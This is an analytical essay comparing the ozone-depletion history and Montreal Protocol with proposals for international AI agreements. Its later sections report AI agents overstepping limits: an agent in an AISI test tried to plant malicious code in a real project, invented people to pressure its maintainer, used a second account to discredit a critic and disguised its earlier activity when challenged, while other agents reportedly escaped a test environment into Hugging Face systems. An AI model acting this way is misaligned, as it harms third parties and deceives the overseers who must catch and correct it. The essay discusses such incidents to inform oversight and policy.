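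The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman points out in *Warning, or False Alarm* (The Synergist, 2015) that people who hear how close a disaster came are only about as cautious as people who have heard of no near miss at all. Describing the disaster as something that "almost happened" removes the false comfort of a near miss but adds little beyond that. Visible harm helps to convey how close the disaster came. *Close encounters* (Dillon) explains that an escape without damage makes a hazard seem less threatening, while signs of damage remind people that they are vulnerable.

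Most of this evidence comes from people responding to imaginary situations, and behaviour outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, some of whom had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm only slightly influenced their decisions about whether to evacuate.

Airlines have more practice with near misses than households do. In a study reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Dillon and Tinsley of Georgetown University examined how airlines respond to them.

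Between 1990 and 2007, American airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Ozone depletion resembled this last group until 1985, because nobody could see any damage.

### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman argues that people who find near misses reassuring are not always mistaken, because the right response depends on what they already know. For safety professionals, each near miss is a warning, because they usually have a rough idea of how many near misses of a given type occur for each accident. If the figure is 50, a rise from 50 near misses a year to 100 means they should expect two accidents a year instead of one.

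Someone who does not know the ratio can reasonably use near misses to estimate it. Suppose that every possible accident rate seems equally likely at the start. After *n* close calls and no accidents, the chance that the next close call will end in an accident is

1/(*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next dangerous event ends in disaster is 50% before any close calls, 33% after one, 8% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. A factory worker who has seen a hundred harmless mistakes therefore has some reason to feel safe. Ozone depletion is only one event, and nobody knows how often global environmental dangers end in disaster, so by this rule it justifies only a little reassurance.

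Looking back from disasters also gives a misleading picture of how often near misses lead to them. Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses in which luck prevented the worst. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it does not show how many were never followed by a disaster. Investigators look for precursors after a tank explodes, but they seldom search the history of tanks that have not exploded. The aviation and nuclear power industries have tried to avoid this problem by collecting reports of near accidents as they happen, a practice described in the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

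### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how one success can support either lesson. Suppose that the world's institutions are either robust, meaning that they usually contain a danger like ozone depletion, or fragile, meaning that they usually do not. For any piece of evidence *E*,

P(robust | *E*) / P(fragile | *E*) = [P(robust) / P(fragile)] × [P(*E* | robust) / P(*E* | fragile)]

The left side is the odds that institutions are robust, given the evidence. The right side is the odds before the evidence, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

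Suppose institutions are equally likely to be robust or fragile, and that a good outcome is 90% likely if they are robust and 40% likely if they are fragile. The likelihood ratio is 90/40, or 2.25, so a success raises the probability of robustness from 50% to 69%. But if we also learn that the success depended on a lucky circumstance, and robust institutions produce that result 20% of the time and fragile ones 30%, the ratio is 20/30 and the probability falls from 50% to 40%. The table shows the other outcomes that these invented figures imply.

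| What happened | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Probability of robustness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of any kind | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Success that did not need luck | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Success that hung on luck | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Failure | 10% | 60% | 14% |

A lucky success is still better news than a failure, but the luck counts against robustness here because it accounts for three-quarters of fragile institutions' successes and less than a quarter of robust institutions' successes.

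The fall to 40% depends on the 20% and 30% figures. If they were swapped, the same lucky success would raise the probability of robustness to 60%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about ozone and disagree about what those facts show, if they differ on how often well-run institutions need luck.

### Which ozone facts count as luck

The third row of the table applies only if one can show that the success depended on the circumstance. The British measurements at Halley at least partly fail this test, because NASA was going to present the same ozone loss three months later. A working backup makes a system more robust, even if its first line of detection nearly closed. Reagan's decision in June 1987 is also less decisive than it looks, since the alternative was probably a weaker treaty rather than no treaty.

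The outcome may well have depended on chlorine being cheaper than bromine, which had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's institutions. The price difference made the institutions' task easier by giving scientists and governments decades longer to respond. Suppose robust institutions would succeed at the easier task 95% of the time and fragile ones 70%. Success then raises the probability of robustness from 50% to 58%, rather than to 69%. Cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, and chemical companies that could profit from replacing their own products, also made the task easier. Luck of this kind makes the success weaker evidence of good governance, but it doesn't make it evidence of bad governance.

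The answer also depends on the institution. The safety tests of the 1930s did not cover the stratosphere, so the good outcome is not evidence in their favour. The governments that tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992 were responding to evidence, and their success is much harder to attribute to chance. A reader can reasonably come to think less of chemical testing and more of treaty-making.

Anyone who examines a long history closely will find moments when it might have gone differently. Suppose historians would find a lucky-looking circumstance in 80% of the successes of robust institutions and 95% of the successes of fragile ones. The chances of a success with such a circumstance are then 72% for a robust institution and 38% for a fragile one. The probability that the institution was robust is 65%, hardly lower than the 69% given the success alone. The account should also include bad luck,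 such as the faulty South Pole reading that made NASA doubt its own correct data, because a history that lists only the fortunate accidents will make the outcome seem more precarious than it was.

Ozone depletion was also only partly a near miss. The world escaped the much larger loss in the simulations, but the ozone hole did form, and it will probably return each spring for decades. The hole did the kind of visible damage that, in the experiments, keeps people from treating an escape as proof of safety. The history is consistent with this. Public interest faded after the spray-can bans of 1978, when nobody had observed a loss, and governments moved to a full phase-out after the hole appeared. But scientists had also established the cause by then, so the visible damage cannot be the only explanation for the phase-out.

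### Successes chosen because they succeeded

The calculations so far treat ozone as if someone had picked it before knowing how it would end. In practice, people who want an example of successful global regulation choose it because it succeeded. Imagine ten global problems, each with a 40% chance of a good outcome under fragile institutions. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

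If institutions are robust, the chance of at least one success among the ten is almost exactly 100%. Knowing that at least one of the ten succeeded therefore leaves the probability that institutions are robust at about 50%. To learn more, we would have to count the failures too, or look at how the success came about. The same objection applies to anyone who searches the past for the most alarming escape.

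### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some disasters are missing from history for a more basic reason, which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). People can look back only on a past that allowed them to exist, so if a type of catastrophe usually kills everyone, any survivors will find few examples in their own past, however common it is. The argument mainly concerns events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from the traces of past ones.

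Their simplest model has two quantities. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity, or its ancestors, survives it. Among worlds that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The table shows the result when the true chance of a catastrophe is 20%.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe | Share of surviving worlds that have had one |
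|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 99% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 0% |

If only one world in ten survives a catastrophe, observers who take their own record at face value will underestimate the danger by a factor of about eight. If none survives, every observer will see a clean record, whatever the true risk. This conclusion assumes that observers take their own survival as given. Some philosophers think observers may instead count their survival as evidence, in which case a long survival does suggest that such catastrophes are rare.

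Either way, the effect is small for ozone. Even the simulated loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer would have left people alive to study it, so the survival chance is close to 100%. That puts ozone in the top rows of the table, where the record is nearly accurate. Historians would also have survived if companies had filled the world's refrigerators and spray cans with bromine compounds. The milder outcome we got may be due to good luck, but it can't be explained by the worse one leaving nobody to record it.

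## The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI agreements

People who want international limits on AI mostly cite the ozone treaty to show that such limits are possible. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one international laboratory the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would forbid anyone else to train a model with more computing power (compute) than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The paper ends by citing the CFC phase-out as a precedent, describing it as a move from CFCs to safer HFCs. This oversimplifies the history, because HFCs are strong greenhouse gases and governments had to add them to the treaty in 2016. The paper also sets aside political feasibility, the question on which the ozone history is most useful.

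In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the Montreal Protocol alongside arms-control treaties to answer people who think regulating AI development is a crazy idea. He warns his audience not to conclude that such regulation would be normal or easy. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods.

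When supporters of limits write treaty text, they borrow more from arms control than from the Montreal Protocol. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists mostly nuclear and other weapons treaties as its precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. This makes sense because arms-control treaties provide for inspections, whereas the Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production. However, in the online essay *The Architecture of the Threshold*, alexbaxter1 calls for a treaty modelled on the protocol, with a verifiable ceiling on the size of training runs.

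Campaigners for AI "red lines", uses or behaviours that no country would permit, also cite the ozone case. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with support from more than 300 prominent people, asks governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers list the Montreal Protocol among about half a dozen treaties that they believe prove countries can cooperate on grave risks. The list includes only agreements that governments reached, so it can show that success is possible but not how often attempts fail.

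*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the campaign, is more careful, treating the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol possible as an open research question. It also notes that some treaties have followed a credible threat in under two and a half years. The Montreal Protocol did so only if the threat is dated to the Halley paper of May 1985. It came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974.

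The campaign's deadline is now less than a month away. In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It would be closer to the Vienna Convention of 1985 than to the Montreal Protocol, since none of those subjects limits how much anyone may build. The Global Call's organisers also hope that the UN's new scientific panel on AI will publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. The panel would then have a role like that of the ozone treaty's expert panels, though those panels advised governments that already had a list of chemicals and a way to tighten the limits.

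### Limits first, and a way out

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws most closely on the design of the ozone treaties. Finke considers when governments should relax or leave an agreement that caps the compute used in training. The Vienna Convention put research first and left limits to a later protocol. Finke reverses the two stages. The cap would apply from the start, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions under which governments could safely raise it.

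Finke's reason is that AI advances quickly and exponentially, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. The speeds do differ, but "linear" describes the ozone case poorly. Demand for CFCs grew by about 10% a year for 25 years, and October ozone over Halley fell by about 30% within a decade.

The table compares the ozone treaty with the two AI proposals.

| | Montreal Protocol | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
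|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Training compute, large groups of AI chips and some research | Training compute |
| Who has to join first | 11 countries with two-thirds of consumption | The United States and China | NATO members and China |
| How limits change | Two-thirds vote, binding on all members six months after notice | A technical body updates them, and either founding country can veto | New organisation proposes conditions, members agree to them |
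| Intended duration | Permanent | Until the danger has passed, perhaps decades | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Leaving | After four years, with a year's notice | 12 months' notice | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

No country has left the Montreal Protocol, but this is weak evidence that countries would stay in an AI agreement, because a country that left the Protocol would have gained only the right to make chemicals that its customers were already replacing. Treaties whose members had more to gain by leaving have a worse record. Finke's survey includes the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left an AI agreement could resume work on a technology that had probably become more valuable in the meantime.

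Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI wants a year so that the other members can make sure the departing country does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing the most capable AI models.

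### Few makers of chips, many holders of models

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of world capacity. AI chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make all the main processors, so inspectors could in principle record every new chip that leaves them.

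Closing the factories stopped the supply of CFCs because every tonne had to be manufactured. But a trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, which anyone who has them can easily copy, so closing a laboratory does not stop people from sharing weights they have already downloaded.

The few leading companies have only a short lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December. By EPA's estimates, American cuts in CFCs would likewise have achieved little in the long run if other countries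 had not joined in.

Supporters of a treaty reply that they do not need to control every model. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing systems and would restrict only the training of stronger ones, which still takes thousands of specialised chips. This is a good answer as long as today's downloadable models are safe enough to leave alone and large training runs remain necessary.

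### A unit that keeps changing

The Montreal Protocol measures chemicals in kilograms weighted by how much ozone they destroy, and a kilogram of CFC-11 does about the same damage no matter who makes it or how. An AI treaty needs a similar unit, and most proposals use training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

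The trouble is that the same amount of compute produces a better model each year, as researchers improve their methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After *n* years, a run at the legal limit *L* is therefore worth

*L* × 3ⁿ

in the methods of the year when the treaty began. The same progress shrinks the number of chips that inspectors have to worry about. The draft requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. The table shows what happens to both limits if research continues at the old pace.

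| Years after the treaty begins | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth in the original methods | Chips that can do what 16 H100s did at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

By the third year a single chip would be enough, and inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns one. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven on its own.

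Recent evidence makes this problem look worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the table's assumptions, in just over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match a 10²⁶ run today. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a limit on chips would probably also slow the discovery of better algorithms. But the number of training operations, which the treaty counts, would become a steadily worse measure of a model's danger.

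One reply is to lower the threshold over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues, who foresaw the problem, proposed in 2023. The ozone treaty offers some support for this, since governments repeatedly tightened its limits and, by the Stimson Center's count, also formally amended it five times. But each tightening of the CFC limits reduced the harm, whereas an AI treaty would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year just to keep the permitted level of ability from rising.

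Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that would make training more efficient or violations harder to detect. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The Montreal Protocol has no comparable ban. Its limits gave chemists a reason to do more research, because customers needed replacements for the restricted chemicals. The main precedents MIRI cites for a research ban come from nuclear secrecy.

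Red lines avoid the compute problem by prohibiting a behaviour directly, but someone then has to define the behaviour and test for it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, contrasts an AI system copying itself without permission, which is identifiable, with "power-seeking", which is much harder to define because a system that asks for more computing time to finish an ordinary task is also gaining resources. The article proposes requiring developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, as operators of nuclear plants must, but concedes that makers of current language models probably could not.

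### Finding the violations

Scientists caught the illegal production of CFC-11 because the gas escapes into the air, which anyone can sample. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, but large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Scher points out that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Smaller groups of chips are harder to find, and his plan for those relies on reporting laws, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

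After finding the chips, inspectors would have to determine what the chips are doing. Running a finished model is legal under the draft, and training a large new one is not. Scher describes several ways to tell them apart:

- Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training needs a constant exchange of data across all of them, while answering users' questions does not.
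- An owner could declare the work done on the chips, and inspectors could repeat a small sample of it elsewhere to see whether the results match.
- The chips themselves could report their work, though the owner might be a government with the skill to tamper with them.

Scher calls this research early-stage and says verifying compliance with a ban on research looks even harder. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors would have to interview them.

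The two treaties also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. About five years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage to the ozone layer. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful violation could kill everyone, so its proposed agreement would allow members to attack a facility with cyber weapons or military force as a last resort. The Montreal Protocol has no comparable provision. The ozone precedent fits better for people who consider the danger less extreme, because they could accept a treaty with weaker enforcement.

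### Substitutes for a product that is dangerous because it works

People used CFCs to keep food cold and make spray cans work. Neither use required putting chlorine in the stratosphere, so chemists could remove the harmful property and keep the useful ones. In AI, useful and harmful capabilities are closely tied. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the same growth in scale that makes a model better at writing code may also make it better at deception or at copying itself.

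Narrow AI systems are the nearest thing to a substitute for general models. The MIRI agreement would still permit them for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation, and they could do some of what general models do. Hausenloy and colleagues also want their laboratory to develop new kinds of general AI that are safe by design. They expect these systems to be less competitive at first, and compare them to unleaded petrol, which caught up after governments restricted leaded petrol.

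The ozone history supports this reply, since DuPont resumed its search for substitutes only when limits looked likely. But chemists had already identified some of the eventual successors to CFCs, so the remaining work was to test them and find ways to make them cheaply. Nobody has yet described a general AI system that is both as capable as the best current models and demonstrably safe. Rules can create a market for a product that is already known, but in this case they could only encourage people to look for one.

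### What the companies want

DuPont earned little from CFCs and expected to make money from their replacements, whereas an AI agreement would restrict AI companies' whole business. Scher contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The ratio of 400 is misleading because it compares a market's size with a company's share value, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC market.

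Several leaders of such companies have asked for a limit, although one would expect the companies to oppose it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

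David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. European officials suspected American CFC producers of something similar in the 1980s, but DeSombre rejects that suspicion. A company can have selfish reasons to support a good rule, so the charge is a reason to read the details closely but does not settle whether the rule would reduce the danger.

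The position of the AI companies resembles that of the American CFC industry in September 1986, which accepted a limit on growth but did not offer to give up its product. Their position also depends on what foreign rivals do. A company that alone waited 60 to 90 days could lose most of its lead over the best downloadable model, which Raschka measured at three months. DuPont wanted other countries in the ozone treaty for the same reason. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

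The two industries made their statements under different pressures, though. American CFC producers could expect domestic rules with or without a treaty, because EPA faced a court deadline. AI companies face no comparable federal deadline, and an adviser to the president is attacking the proposal as too strict.

### Military value

CFCs had some military uses, but generals did not expect to win a war by having more of them than the enemy. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, and they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

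The Global Call's organisers answer that governments agreed to the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons at the height of the Cold War. Those treaties are better precedents here than the ozone one, but they also show the risk of cheating, since Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had violated the ban on biological weapons. Scher argues that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon because it would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would have its own reason to stop, as the United States did to cut CFCs, but governments would be hard to convince. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which is alarming, but most gave a lower figure.

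So far the United States and China have agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This agreement is a little like the spray-can bans of 1978, because it deals with a real danger and neither side had to give up anything it badly wanted.

### Trade limits and payments

Trade restrictions could work better in an AI treaty than they did in the Montreal Protocol. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have members refuse, as a rule, to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty could often build its own CFC plant, as China and India did. Very few countries could build an advanced chip factory, so exclusion would hurt more.

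Besides chips, an outsider needs model weights and research ideas, which cross borders without passing through customs. Members could also hardly refuse all goods and software made with the help of AI. The ozone negotiators faced a much smaller version of that problem with goods made using CFCs, and gave up on restricting them. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that trade limits do not get a group started, which applies here too. The obvious founders are the United States and China, and neither can be sure that exclusion would stop the other for long.

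The proposals contain less about payment. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Hausenloy and colleagues would share their laboratory's scientific results with every member, since discoveries can be copied at almost no cost. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would fund its agency through contributions based on the United Nations dues scale, as the ozone fund does, but the money would pay for inspections and administration, not for members' losses.

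Benefits of this kind might well be enough for a country with no frontier laboratory. The United States, China and their companies would lose the most, and nobody is rich enough to compensate them. Rich countries had paid about $2.3 billion into the ozone fund by 2007, roughly a two-thousandth of Scher's figure for the value of Nvidia alone. The two leading countries would therefore join only if they thought the limits were worth what they would lose.

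### Whether governments could start small

The most general reply to these differences is that the first ozone controls were also weak, yet within three years governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

MIRI describes a similar path for AI. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Then they would negotiate limits that each could verify, and other countries would join. None of the early steps requires either government to accept that superintelligence would be fatal.

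Starting small suited CFCs because the harm from delay built up gradually and the first treaty included a way to strengthen it. Early AI agreements would likewise need a way to add limits quickly, and the harm from delay may not build up gradually. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Chips are also spreading to more owners each year, which makes them harder to track. MIRI would prefer to go straight to the full agreement, but offers the gradual route because it does not expect governments to do so.

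## The late discovery of the ozone hole as a warning about AI

Starting with weak rules and tightening them later works only if people notice the danger in time. Those who treat the ozone story as a warning about AI doubt that people will notice AI's dangers in time, because they noticed the damage from CFCs so late.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list CFCs alongside lead, asbestos, radium, tobacco and thalidomide, all of which people once thought safe. They conclude that companies should release AI systems slowly, so that flaws appear before they affect many people. Grey and Segerie class the harm from CFCs as an accident, in which well-meaning engineers who made better refrigerators and fire extinguishers unknowingly damaged the ozone layer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a narrower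 lesson, that a product can harm people who never use it, and applies it to data centres' energy use.

The history of CFCs complicates the advice to release AI systems slowly. Freon took years to win even a small share of the refrigerant market, and nobody learned anything about ozone in that time. A slow release helps when early users suffer the harm or when somebody is measuring where the harm would appear.

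These writers mention CFCs only in passing. They don't compare the Antarctic stations with AI testing, or the ozone timetable with forecasts about AI, so only the history can support those comparisons.

### Reactions missing from the models

In the early 1980s atmospheric scientists knew that chlorine destroys ozone, but their models left out the reactions on cloud particles and so predicted a small, slow loss. The closest equivalent in AI is an ability or behaviour that developers discover only after training or releasing a model. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-4 could reason in several steps although nobody had deliberately taught it to. They also describe KataGo, a program that played Go far better than people until researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently.

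A more serious case came in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It gave them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that one agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because with earlier models this instruction had not seemed clearly necessary.

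AI researchers have an advantage over atmospheric chemists, who could not rerun the Antarctic spring of 1980 with one ingredient changed. Within three months of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had rebuilt AISI's test and run it again, as they report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Ozone researchers needed about three years after the Halley paper to establish a cause.

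Still, the replays show only a pattern of behaviour. The chemists eventually understood how pairs of ClO molecules destroy ozone, so they could calculate the loss at any concentration. Nobody can yet calculate from the July results how a more capable model will behave.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the cloud reactions missing from the ozone models made a known harm worse, whereas an unexpected ability in an AI model may be harmless or useful, as multi-step reasoning usually is. Such surprises show that developers' forecasts are poor, but not that they underestimate the danger.

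### Ozone stations and AI tests

AISI caught the July attack after a general security alarm on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The activity had begun on 25 July, and no system was monitoring the tests as they ran. AISI then began searching old evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, much as Shanklin had worked through the piles of record sheets from Halley.

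An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, helped stop the attack. SC Media reports that Demir warned the maintainer that the proposed code would install malware, and that the agent then used a second account to try to discredit Demir. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Another incident that month followed the same pattern. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The Reuters reporter Seetharaman wrote that the agents were OpenAI's and had broken out of a test environment. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Willison (2026) was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed.

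Small samples are a problem in AI testing too. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. The remaining five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs between them. If *p* is the true chance of such behaviour in one run, the chance of seeing none in 44 is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁴

The probability of a clean record over 44 runs falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.6%, so such a record is compatible with an average rate of one run in 15. The nine Mythos 5 runs are also weaker evidence than they look because they were not independent, like neighbouring ozone stations that share the same weather. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

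AI is, however, watched far more closely than CFCs were in 1974. Most of what people then knew about the amount of CFCs in the air came from Lovelock and one detector. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company now monitors everything its Astra models do internally, including their written reasoning, and staff cannot use a new model until it passes an alignment evaluation. The public AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 reports of harm or near harm. AISI shut down its July tests within an hour of the alarm and told the public a week later, whereas the Antarctic loss went unreported for about nine years.

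This is a strong objection, and it refutes any simple claim that nobody is looking. But more data would not have helped much in the ozone case, because NASA's satellite recorded most of the fall in October ozone and apparently nobody looked for a trend. Scientists at least knew what to plot, since October ozone over Halley was normally about 300 Dobson units. AI has no comparable measure with a known normal value. An incident database can grow because models are behaving worse, more people are using them, or journalists are paying more attention.

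The entries can also be unreliable. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an AI-written summary for a public incident monitor, states that OpenAI had paused development of its Astra model, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported only that the company was pausing some portions of the work.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, found that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems, but that developers do not routinely track many of the properties those methods depend on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that recent models are becoming harder to oversee. By contrast, a Dobson instrument, which measures ozone, worked about as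 well in 1984 as in 1956.

### Whether people would recognise a warning shot

AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes a warning sign, any event that increases concern about a risk, from a trigger event, which shocks the public. The July incidents were clearly warning signs. Whether they were also warning shots depends on what a warning shot has to do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists criteria that an event must meet to bring about effective action. Its examples are pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, but the criteria also apply to the ozone hole and the AISI test.

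| Criterion | Ozone hole | AISI test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough to act on | Yes, though too late to prevent the hole itself | Yes, if the worst danger is still ahead |
| Makes a strong impression | Yes, once newspapers printed the maps | Weakly, since the attack failed |
| Sudden | Yes, as news | Yes, over four days |
| Unexpected | Yes | Partly: more severe than AISI anticipated, but people had predicted such behaviour for years |
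| Clearly caused by the technology | Only from late 1987 | Yes, at once |
| Turns people against the technology | Yes | Unclear |
| A response is ready | Yes, talks on CFCs were under way | Only proposals |

The table shows a trade-off between the two cases. Investigators learned the cause of the AI agent's attack immediately from its own logs, while scientists took more than two years to establish the cause of the ozone hole. But the hole was a measured loss over a whole continent, and the agent's attack failed. Even the hole might not have concerned the public. On *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention about lessons for AI, a scientist who had worked in Antarctica recalled wondering whether people would care about a place so remote.

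People also have to agree on what an event means. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, as quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. Elsewhere Gwern says that early failures will look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child's death threats. The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in partly supports this. Willison discusses commentary on whether it was the first known runaway AI agent or a very bad marketing stunt.

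The same difficulty arose in the experiments on near misses, and when scientists told Chubachi to check the instrument at Syowa. A second, independent record soon settled the question about the instrument. AISI's rerun of its own test is a partial check of the same kind, though a check by an outside group would be better. AISI said in August that it planned an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

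### Whether a warning shot would bring rules

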